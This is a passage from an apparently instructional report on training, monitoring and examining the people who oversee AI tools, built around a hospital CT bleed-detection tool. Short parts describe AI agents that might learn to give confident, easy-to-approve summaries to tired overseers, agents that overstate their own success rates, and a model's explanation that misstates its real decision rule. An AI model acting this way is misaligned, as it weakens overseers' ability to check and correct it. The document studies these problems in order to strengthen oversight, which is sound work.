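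The training did not help students with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid was silent.

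A hospital should therefore expose radiologists to each important kind of failure during training. If they see only false flags, they may learn to question flags but still trust the tool when it finds nothing. Training should also include missed bleeds and scans that the tool never analysed.

Looking at the right information may not be enough. About one in five of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every measurement needed to disprove it. More practice in checking would not have helped them much, because they had checked and drawn the wrong conclusion. A radiologist who looks at a calcium deposit and accepts that it is blood makes the same kind of mistake, and needs practice in telling the two apart.

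The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, concluding that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias in novices or experts. That conclusion is compatible with the spacecraft experiment if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some trained students still missed the failures. The experiment took place immediately after the training, so it does not show whether the benefit would last for months.

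Trainers can also teach people where a particular system tends to fail. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), Mozannar and colleagues had people practise on examples of an AI system's strengths and weaknesses. The practice made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in poor-quality road images with the system's help, but had no clear benefit for answering exam-style questions, possibly because people can see when an image is blurred, while a question may give no sign that the AI will get it wrong. Radiologists can probably learn to recognise motion and metal streaks as warnings, but they will find it harder to learn a weakness that leaves no trace on the scan.

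### When pilots did not know that a function existed

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX show that leaving a function out of training can be dangerous. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and the pilots' manuals did not explain it.

On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The pilots countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as a contributing factor, because this made it harder for the pilots to respond correctly. The committee also found faults in the software's design and the sensor's maintenance.

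A different crew had faced the same problem on the same aircraft the day before. They knew nothing about MCAS either, but they switched off the motor that was moving the stabiliser and landed safely. People can sometimes stop a function they don't understand if they recognise its effect and know which switch controls it. The crew were also partly lucky, because an off-duty pilot happened to be in the cockpit to help.

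After the first crash, Boeing and the US aviation regulator told airlines how to respond to the fault. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 still crashed five months later, killing 157 people. Its pilots switched off the motor but then struggled to move the stabiliser by hand at high speed. Knowing which switch to use is little help to people who have never practised the steps that follow.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found a related mistake in how Boeing had tested pilots' reactions. The tests simulated the unwanted nose-down movement, but not the sensor failure that would cause it. In the accidents, that failure also set off several alarms, which the pilots had to interpret at the same time.

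Hospitals can draw two rules from this case. Overseers should know everything an AI tool does on its own, even if they don't need to know how it does it. If a new version of the haemorrhage tool starts moving unflagged scans down the reading list, a radiologist who hasn't heard about the change may assume that a patient near the bottom has only just arrived. Rehearsals should also reproduce the whole situation, including the ringing phone and the crowded reading list, instead of presenting each fault alone.

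### How skills fade when a machine does the work

Overseers can lose skills even after good initial training. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to leave people with the hardest part of a job while depriving them of practice at it. Designers automate what they can and ask a human operator to take over when the automation fails. The operator then faces an unusual situation that requires more skill than usual. But physical skills deteriorate without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall.

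Bainbridge also noticed that the first operators of an automated plant may do well because they learned the work by hand. Their successors won't have that experience. A hospital could easily misread its early results with an AI tool in the same way, because its current radiologists learned to read head CTs before the tool arrived. She recommended that operators regularly take manual control, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

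People can also lose track of a situation without losing any skill. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this *out-of-the-loop* problem with a navigation task in which an expert system helped people make decisions. When the system failed, people who had left the decisions to it took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. Those who had kept more control were less affected. The experiment was short, so people had little time to forget how to do the task, and passive watching was the likely cause.

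Passive watching and loss of skill need different remedies. A radiologist who records a reading before seeing the tool's output stays involved in the case, which should help prevent passive watching. To keep their skill over months or years, radiologists need regular practice at reading scans without the tool.

Some medical evidence suggests that the slower kind of loss is real. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps. In colonoscopies without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

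*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, recommends regular structured work without AI, which it compares to pilots practising flying without autopilot. It also proposes asking whether the overseer could still do the job unaided. This is a good test for the radiologist, who must catch bleeds the tool misses. It is less suitable for the clinical safety officer, who never read scans and instead needs practice at finding faults in records.

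### What people learn when AI helps them

People who learn a job with AI assistance may never acquire the skill that others risk losing. Shen and Tamkin studied this in a randomised trial with 52 programmers (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). None had used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that handle several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant, based on the 2024 chat model GPT-4o, that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

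The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The gap was largest on questions where people had to find and explain errors in code, the skill an overseer of AI-written code needs most. The AI group was also not significantly faster on average, because some people spent a long time composing questions for the assistant. But everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people working without AI ran out of time.

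Shen and Tamkin attribute the difference partly to the mistakes people made while coding. The typical programmer without AI had to fix three errors, while the typical programmer with AI ran into only one. To fix several of these errors, people had to learn how Trio worked.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and grouped the people with AI by how they had used it.

| How people used the assistant | Number of people | Average time | Average quiz score |
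|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

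In both the most successful approach and one of the least successful, people let the AI write the code, but the two people who used the most successful approach then asked questions about it. Copying the code out by hand made no noticeable difference, so slowing people down is probably not enough unless they also think about what they are doing.

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. Those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio, so the table does not prove that asking questions raised their scores. The main comparison, between people with and without AI, is much stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned them at random. Even so, it covers about an hour of learning one library, and a quiz is a rough guide to how well someone would supervise real work. Shen and Tamkin expect AI agents, which do more of the work by themselves,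 to reduce learning further, but they did not test this.

The results suggest that trainee radiologists should read a scan before looking at the tool's output, and then question that output. If the tool highlights a region that the trainee passed over, they could try to explain the difference before asking a senior colleague. A trainee who starts each scan with the highlighted region may write equally good reports but learn less from them.

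In one of the trial's pilot studies, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a later one, with stricter instructions, about 25% still did. A hospital that wants its staff to practise without the tool should therefore switch it off.

### Whether AI agents degrade the people who oversee them

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues for a stronger claim, that overseeing AI agents damages the abilities that oversight requires. Agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction. An agent may produce plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. People get tired of these requests and begin to approve them without paying attention. Over time, according to the paper, they also lose the skills needed to notice a mistake.

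Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on other people's research, and the evidence is stronger for some parts than for others. It is strongest on inattention while people are using AI. The paper cites, for example, work on automation bias and a study in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

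The claim of a lasting loss of ability has less support. The paper cites surveys, people's accounts of their own difficulties, and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Brain connectivity while writing an essay is very different from the ability to catch an agent's mistakes six months later. A direct test would randomly assign people to oversee agents or do the same work themselves, then compare how many errors each group could find after several months.

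The most speculative part is a feedback loop. If developers train agents on the approvals of tired overseers, the agents might learn to produce confident, simple summaries that are easy to approve, which would make careful oversight even rarer. This could happen wherever approval counts as success in training, but Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential problem and do not demonstrate it.

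They also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they adapted to search engines. They answer that a search engine gives people information to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan that is still unfolding. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects. These are good reasons to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but they don't show that people will fail to adapt.

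The evidence supports the worry that people lose skill, or never gain it, when they approve work without engaging with it. The paper's claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is probably too general, since some people in Shen and Tamkin's trial who questioned the AI's work learned a good deal from it. Most of the paper's remedies are inexpensive, so an organisation can act now. They include having overseers record their own view first, giving them breaks, rotating them between assisted and unassisted work, and planting known errors to see whether they notice.

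### A practice schedule for the haemorrhage tool

Radiologists should first show that they can read head CTs without the tool. Otherwise, the hospital can't tell whether their later success comes from their own skill or from the tool. Next, they can learn how a scan moves through the system, everything the tool does automatically, and how to carry on without it. This takes less time than a course on neural networks and lets them infer more.

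Overseers can then study real scans that show the tool's known weaknesses, along with some that look difficult but that the tool reads correctly. Without the correctly read scans, they might learn to distrust every blurred image. The last stage is a simulated reading session in which the tool fails without warning. The tool should both miss bleeds and raise false flags, since practice with one kind of failure may not help with another.

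After that, ordinary work gives overseers too little practice with failures. The tool in the earlier example misses 4 bleeds in 1,000 scans. A radiologist who reads 200 head CTs a month would encounter one of these misses about every five weeks, and might not realise it. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 scans would come up about once every four years.

The hospital can fill this gap with *seeded errors*, known faults that it plants among normal cases to see whether an overseer catches them. Planted scans must never reach a real patient's record, so the safest place for them is a separate practice list. But radiologists will then know they are practising and may be more careful than usual.

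Regular reading without the tool serves a different purpose, preserving the radiologist's own skill. The tool's flags should be hidden until the radiologist has recorded a finding. Flagged scans move to the top of the reading list, which can reveal the flag, so some sessions should use old scans in random order. None of the experiments above establishes how often to do this. A hospital could start with one session a month, compare the results over time, and lengthen the interval if nobody gets worse. Trainees need more unaided reading than experienced staff because they are still learning the skill.

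The hospital should also decide in advance what will trigger retraining.

| Trigger | Who needs training | What to practise |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the tool | Everyone who has to predict its behaviour | Scans on which the old and new versions disagree |
| A new automatic function | Everyone who uses or oversees the tool | Recognising its effects and switching it off |
| A new scanner or group of patients | Clinicians, the senior radiologist and the safety officer | Failures that the change is likely to cause |
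| A newly discovered kind of failure | The people who are supposed to catch it | A simulated session that includes it |
| Too many missed seeded errors | The person who missed them | The kind of error they missed |
| A long period without unaided reading | The radiologist concerned | Reading without the tool |

The hospital must decide how many missed errors should lead to retraining. Suppose it expects radiologists to catch 90% of seeded errors and gives each of them 20. If it retrained everyone who missed even one, it would retrain about 88% of the radiologists who just meet the standard, because a person with a 90% success rate will usually miss one or two. If it retrained only those who missed five or more, it would retrain about 4% of that group and about three quarters of the radiologists whose success rate had fallen to 70%. To catch more of the radiologists who had fallen to 70%,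 the hospital would have to use more seeded errors or accept more unnecessary retraining.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for other signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. These are weaker evidence, since a radiologist may be reading faster because they have improved. They acknowledge that close monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and staff who think their employer will use the results against them have a reason to game the measures. It is therefore better to respond to a faster pace by giving the reviewer a few seeded errors than by disciplining them.

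Model updates deserve special attention because knowledge that was correct for the old version can cause mistakes with the new one. A radiologist may have learned from hundreds of cases that when a bleed-detection tool flags a small bright spot, the spot is usually calcium. If the new version no longer confuses calcium with blood, the few such spots it still flags are more likely to be real bleeds, and dismissing them out of habit becomes dangerous.

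Before the new version goes live, the hospital can run both versions on the same archive of scans and collect the cases where they disagree. If there are only a few dozen, the radiologists can review them in an afternoon. If there are hundreds with no obvious pattern, the hospital should treat the update as a new tool and repeat the training. The hospital can't make this comparison in time if the supplier changes the model without telling anyone, so the contract should require notice of every update and enough time to test it.

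## Testing whether people can predict what a model will do

After training its radiologists, a hospital needs to find out whether they have learned where the haemorrhage tool goes wrong. The hospital can show them new scans and ask what the tool will do with each one. This is better than asking them to list the tool's weaknesses, which would only test recall. In a *prediction test* like this, a person forecasts a model's output on unseen or altered inputs. Researchers call a model *simulatable* if people can do this accurately.

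### Forward and counterfactual prediction

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) describes two forms of the test. In the first, *forward prediction*, a person sees an input, and perhaps an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model does, even if the model is wrong. For example, a radiologist who sees a harmless calcium deposit but expects the model to flag it should answer "flag".

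In *counterfactual prediction*, the person sees an input and the model's output, then considers a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim had people work out what would have to change to produce a different output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this version, in which users edit one attribute and succeed if the model's prediction changes. Other researchers make the change themselves and ask people to predict the new output, which makes the answers easier to mark. For example, an examiner could erase a bright spot from a flagged scan, ask whether the tool would still flag it, and run the tool on the edited scan to get the answer.

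Either form can also show whether an explanation helps. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used this procedure for forward prediction:

1. People study examples of inputs with the model's outputs, but no explanations.
2. They predict the model's outputs for new inputs.
3. They study the same examples again, now with explanations.
4. They predict the outputs for the new inputs a second time.

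The change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4 estimates the effect of the explanations. Some of that change could come from studying the examples twice. Researchers could measure this with a control group that restudies the examples without explanations.

The examples shown with explanations have to differ from the test inputs. If the examiner showed the tool's heat map for a test scan, the highlighted region would reveal that the tool had flagged the scan.

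### Scoring the test

Scoring people by the share of outputs they predict correctly can be very misleading when the model is usually right. If the tool reads 90% of scans correctly, a perfect radiologist who has never heard of it can predict 90% of its outputs just by saying what each scan shows.

Hase and Bansal avoided this by choosing inputs on which the model was wrong half the time. For the CT tool, an examiner could use 40 scans: 10 correct flags, 10 false flags, 10 missed bleeds and 10 clear scans that the tool passed. Someone who always gives the right diagnosis will now predict only 20 of the 40 outputs. Let P be the share of outputs that the radiologist predicts correctly, and B the share that they would get by giving the right diagnosis every time. Then

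score = (P − B) / (1 − B)

A score of 0 means that the radiologist predicted the tool's outputs no better than the right diagnoses alone would, and 1 means that every prediction was correct. If the radiologist predicts 17 of the 20 outputs that were right and 12 of the 20 that were wrong, P is 29/40, or 0.725, and B is 0.5, so the score is 0.225/0.5 = 0.45. Real radiologists sometimes misread scans, so a more careful examiner would also ask the radiologist what each scan shows and calculate B from those answers.

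The examiner should report the two parts of the result separately, because errors are much rarer in ordinary work than in the test. The tool in the earlier example makes 99 errors in 1,000 scans. At the same rates, this radiologist would foresee about 59 of them, but would also wrongly predict about 135 errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how the radiologist uses the predictions. It may be worthwhile to look again at all 194 scans, but not to dismiss the tool's output on all of them, since the tool is right on about 135.

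A similar formula measures the benefit of an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain in accuracy by the largest gain that was possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the radiologist goes from 29 correct predictions to 32 after seeing explanations, the explanations have corrected 3 of 11 mistakes, a normalised gain of 27%. An improvement of three scans could easily be luck, so researchers average over many people and inputs.

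### Three kinds of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers tended to judge whether a model was interpretable on the principle of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed three kinds of evaluation, which differ in how close they come to real use:

- *Application-grounded* evaluation studies real users doing the real task, such as radiologists reading scans with the tool.
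- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives people a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. Prediction tests belong here. They are cheaper, partly because people without specialist training can often take part.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure something that they expect to make a model understandable, such as how few features it uses.

Tests that use simplified tasks are useful only if their results carry over to real work. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open which tasks meet this condition, and several later experiments suggest that researchers can't assume a given task does.

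### Which explanations improve prediction

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on 32 undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions about two types of model. One type judged whether a film review was positive, and the other judged from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing any explanations, the students correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for incomes. The table shows how much their accuracy changed afterwards, in percentage points.

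| Explanation | Reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the most influential features (LIME) | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| A rule that nearly guarantees the output (Anchor) | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| A similar known case (prototype) | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Edits that would change the output (decision boundary) | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only the 11.3-point gain was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal instead grouped the results by type of test, similar cases also produced a significant gain, improving counterfactual prediction by 9.5 points. But they made 20 comparisons, and one would probably have passed the usual threshold by chance even if no explanation worked. The uncertainty ranges were also wide, so some of the other explanations may have helped without the experiment detecting it.

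One of the test items shows how a true explanation can fail to help. A model had rated a review of "a bittersweet film" as positive, and the Anchor rule was that the word "bittersweet" made a positive rating very likely. The students then had to predict the rating after "bittersweet" became "teary" and a few other words changed. The rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so the students could not use it to predict the new rating. Similarly, a radiologist who learns that the tool nearly always flags large bright areas cannot tell from this what it will do when a scan contains only a small one.

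### Why a transparent model can hide its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used four experiments with 3,800 people to test whether people who can see how a simple model works will notice when it goes wrong. In the first, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments, most of them with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and people either saw its formula or did not. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so only the presentation differed. For each of twelve test apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

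People who saw the two-feature formula predicted the model best. But on ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who had the eight-feature model without its formula, even though following it would have improved their estimates.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it set the price too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and lower prices, gave the same result.

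The formula probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they heard about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, a note about the unusual apartments almost removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula. The participants were members of the public judging property, and a radiologist may be harder to distract from a scan. Still, both remedies are easy to apply in radiology. Radiologists can record their own reading first, and the display can mark scans that show movement or metal streaks.

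### When a prediction test gives the wrong answer

A prediction test forces people to think about the AI system, which they may not do at work. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, examined whether this difference matters. Their simulated AI system judged from a photograph whether fat made up more than a certain share of a meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it recognised.

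In one experiment, 183 people predicted the system's answers. In another, 102 people judged the food themselves, and 65 of them had the system's answers and explanations to help.

| Result | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the system's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Share who preferred it in the prediction test | 62% | 38% |
| Share who preferred it when judging food | 37% | 63% |
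| Correct judgements of food when the system was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A company that relied on prediction accuracy would have found no difference between the explanations. If it had asked people who used the system for real decisions, it would have chosen the list, even though the list left them worse at catching errors. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists tiring to check and just accepted the system's answer.

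They also asked 11 people to judge the food while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as in the prediction test. The group was small, but having to speak may have made them examine the explanations more carefully. If so, an oral examination may make people seem more careful than they are when nobody is listening.

### Predicting language models and agents

The haemorrhage tool does one job, so a radiologist can learn how it behaves from a few hundred scans. People use language models for far more tasks than they could check, so they have to generalise from a few answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people do this. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected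 18,972 such judgements across 79 subjects and types of task.

People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' abilities did not always follow the same pattern. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest models could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would have given them, because a few good answers had made people overconfident. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees it solve multivariable problems will trust it with single-variable ones too, and may get more wrong answers than from a model that can do only arithmetic, whose limits are obvious.

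*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments in which people were good at using someone's performance on one task to predict how that person would do on another, but poor at doing the same for a language model. Participants seemed to assume that what is hard for people is also hard for the model. The experiments used older models. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are not necessarily easier to predict.

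Language models can also give different answers to the same question, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a single run is a poor basis for scoring predictions. An examiner should run the model many times on each input and ask people to predict how often it will respond in a certain way. Mayne and colleagues estimated that, for one open model, this randomness would limit even someone who always predicted the most likely answer to a normalised gain of 78%.

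An overseer may need to predict whether an AI agent will complete a long task. Simply asking the agent can produce an overestimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Telling the agents to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates, but an overseer would still do better to start from the agent's record on similar tasks.

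### Whether a model's own explanations help

Language models can also explain their answers in plain language, which overseers may find easier to use than feature weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested how well 28 people could predict the answers of GPT-4, a model from 2023. People saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to an altered version of the question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. With the explanation, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That gain of about 15 correct predictions out of 700 may be due to chance.

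Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also answered the new question. When the new question changed a condition the explanation had not mentioned, people still had to guess. Some abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail.

How much explanations help people predict a model's output also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries, but helped much less with its medical suggestions.

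AI systems seem to benefit more from these explanations than people do. Mayne and colleagues examined the explanations of 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as predictors, and the explanations gave them normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Explanations by an unrelated model that had given the same answer produced gains only 1.7 to 4.3 points lower. Most of the benefit therefore came from having a sensible reason for the answer, and only a little depended on the explanation coming from the model itself.

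Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. An overseer who believed the explanation would have predicted that it would go straight again.

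AI systems are much cheaper test subjects than people, but their scores may not show whether an explanation would help a person predict a model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), AI predictors often scored above 70% without any examples or explanations, on test sets where giving the correct label every time would have scored 50%. The predictors seem to have done the task themselves, making many of the same mistakes as the model they were supposed to predict. When the researchers replaced the labels with codes to prevent this, the best "explanation" was one that revealed what each code meant. In Hong and Roth's study, an AI judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. If a supplier claims that its explanations help overseers, a hospital should therefore ask whether the test subjects were people.

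More direct information about a model's internal mechanism does not necessarily help either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to find odd behaviour in language models and test its causes. One model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the agent renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The paper also tested whether other AI systems could predict if such edits would change a model's behaviour. They predicted no better with three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words than they did by reading the conversation alone.

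The tools usually detected both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but their output hardly ever included the causal link between the two. Similarly, people in Kieras's experiment who learned the phaser's physics knew more about the device, but not how its controls affected it. The subjects in the tool study were AI systems, and people might use the same tools better or worse.

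### Why people's ratings of their own understanding mislead

The easiest alternative to a test is a questionnaire that asks overseers how well they understand the tool. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments by Rozenblit and Keil that show why this is unreliable. People rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then explained step by step how four of these things worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated their understanding again, the ratings fell. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was stronger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

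One cause may be that people confuse knowing how to operate something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know how to connect it, not how radio waves carry sound. A radiologist who ticks "I understand how the tool works" may similarly mean they know where to find the score. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that AI could make the illusion worse, because people tend to feel they know what they can easily look up.

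Ratings of explanations have the same weakness. Hase and Bansal asked students how well each explanation showed why the model had reached its output. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly improve prediction, and the study found no evidence that students who rated an explanation highly were more likely to predict the model correctly. A hospital can still use ratings to learn, for example, which explanations staff will read. Asking staff to write down how the tool behaves before they rate their understanding can make their self-assessments more realistic.

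### Whether people and AI do better together

The final test of oversight is whether the radiologist and the tool together make good decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents add new studies as they appear, estimates this shortfall at 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52).

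This comparison is demanding because even if people do much better with the AI's help, the result counts as a loss if the AI alone would have done slightly better. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people judged 46% of plates correctly on their own and 74% with the system's answers and explanations, while the system alone was correct on 75%. Whether that result is a success depends on whether anyone would have let the system decide alone.

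Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI tended to gain when the people were better than the AI at the task, and lose when the AI was better. This is probably because more skilled people are better at recognising which outputs to reject. The radiologist in the earlier example reads scans more accurately than the tool, so the hospital has some reason to hope for a gain. A much better tool could turn that gain into a loss, because the radiologist might then overrule more correct outputs than wrong ones. But the average covers very different tasks, so the hospital still has to compare its own radiologists' reports with and without the tool.

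### Which level a prediction test measures

A prediction test measures only part of the application level of understanding of the system's behaviour. It shows whether a person can anticipate what the system will do, but not whether they will override it or escalate a problem.

Predicting a model's decisions doesn't establish comprehension either, because people can learn a pattern without being able to explain it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separately tested whether people who could predict the AI's decisions could also put its decision rule into words. A prediction test also doesn't measure the evaluation level. A radiologist may correctly predict that the tool will miss bleeds on streaky scans without knowing whether this makes it unfit to reorder the reading list.

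The scoring formula is designed to remove the effect of a person's knowledge of the task domain, which they often need to catch a mistake. A radiologist who reads every scan perfectly but knows nothing about the tool would score 0, yet could still correct all of its errors. The clinician's role requires knowledge of both head CTs and the tool, so the hospital has to test the clinician on both.

Other roles need different predictions. The safety officer could forecast how the alert rate and the number of missed bleeds will change when a new scanner arrives, and the developer could forecast the effect of raising the alert threshold. For the developer of a general-purpose model, the hardest prediction is whether training will lead to dangerous behaviour in new situations.

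An examiner testing radiologists can get three answers for each scan. The radiologist first reports what the scan shows, then predicts what the AI tool will do, and finally sees the tool's output and decides what to report. The first answer tests the radiologist's reading, the second tests their knowledge of the tool, and a change between the first and the last shows whether the tool swayed them. Being asked for a prediction will make radiologists more alert to the tool than they would be on a busy shift, so the hospital also needs to plant errors in work where nobody asks for a prediction.

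## Writing an examination and setting the pass mark

A hospital that tests its radiologists on the haemorrhage tool must decide what to ask and how many mistakes to allow. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long made both decisions for people who supervise highly automated machines, and hospitals can borrow much of their approach.

### How the US examines reactor operators

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who operate commercial reactors, and its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (NUREG-1021) explains how to examine them. The 2021 edition sorts written questions into three levels taken from Bloom's taxonomy. Level 1 is memory, such as knowing the pressure at which a pump starts. Level 2 is comprehension, such as recognising how two systems affect each other. Level 3 covers application, analysis and synthesis, and requires candidates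 to predict an event or solve a problem.

Reactor operator candidates answer 75 multiple-choice questions, of which 50–60% must be above level 1. Senior operator candidates answer another 25, at least half of them above level 1. The pass mark is 80% overall, and senior candidates also need 70% on their extra questions. These rules make it very hard to pass from memory alone. If half the questions test memory, a candidate who gets all of those right and guesses the rest from four options will score 62.5% on average. Guessing still helps candidates near the pass mark, since someone who knows 73% of the answers can expect to score about 80%.

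A written examination can't show what people do under pressure, so there is also an operating test. In its first part, candidates perform separate tasks, such as lining up a system, and must complete 80% of them satisfactorily. An examiner can fail a candidate on a completed task if the candidate's answers to follow-up questions reveal a severe lack of understanding.

In the second part, a crew handles two or three emergencies or faults in a simulator, each lasting an hour or more. Some of the tasks are critical to safety, and a candidate who fails more than one fails the simulator test, however well they did on everything else. A mistake counts even if a crewmate corrects it, because the examiners grade what would have happened without the correction. A hospital should likewise count a bleed as missed if the radiologist passes over it and a colleague then points it out.

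The NRC also wants critical tasks to have clear limits. A correction to the standard gives the example of an instruction to start a pump if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch. An operator who waited until the pressure reached zero would still have followed the instruction. The instruction "Overrule the tool when it misses a bleed" has the same flaw unless the hospital adds a deadline.

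### Levels of learning in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Aviation Instructor's Handbook* illustrates four levels of learning with a student pilot who is being taught to enter a left turn. At the rote level, she can repeat the five steps. At the understanding level, she knows how the controls produce a turn, but may still get her first one wrong. At the application level, she can enter turns consistently. At the correlation level, she can combine turns with everything else involved in flying the traffic pattern around an airport.

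The handbook says that instructors too often stop at application. Examiners of AI overseers could easily make the same mistake by presenting one scan at a time. At work, a radiologist may have to deal with a false flag from the tool while noticing that another patient's scan never reached it, so some examination sessions should include several things that need attention at once.

Pilots must also meet the FAA's Airman Certification Standards, which list what an applicant must know, do and manage as risks for each task. Many of the standards are measurable. In a steep turn, for example, a private pilot has to stay within 100 feet of the starting altitude and 10 knots of the starting speed. If the standard were only "demonstrates an understanding of steep turns", each examiner would have to decide what counts as passing.

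### Turning a role's requirements into a test

The clinician who uses the haemorrhage tool needs three kinds of understanding, and each requires its own test.

| Required level | Suitable test | Tempting but weaker test |
|---|---|---|
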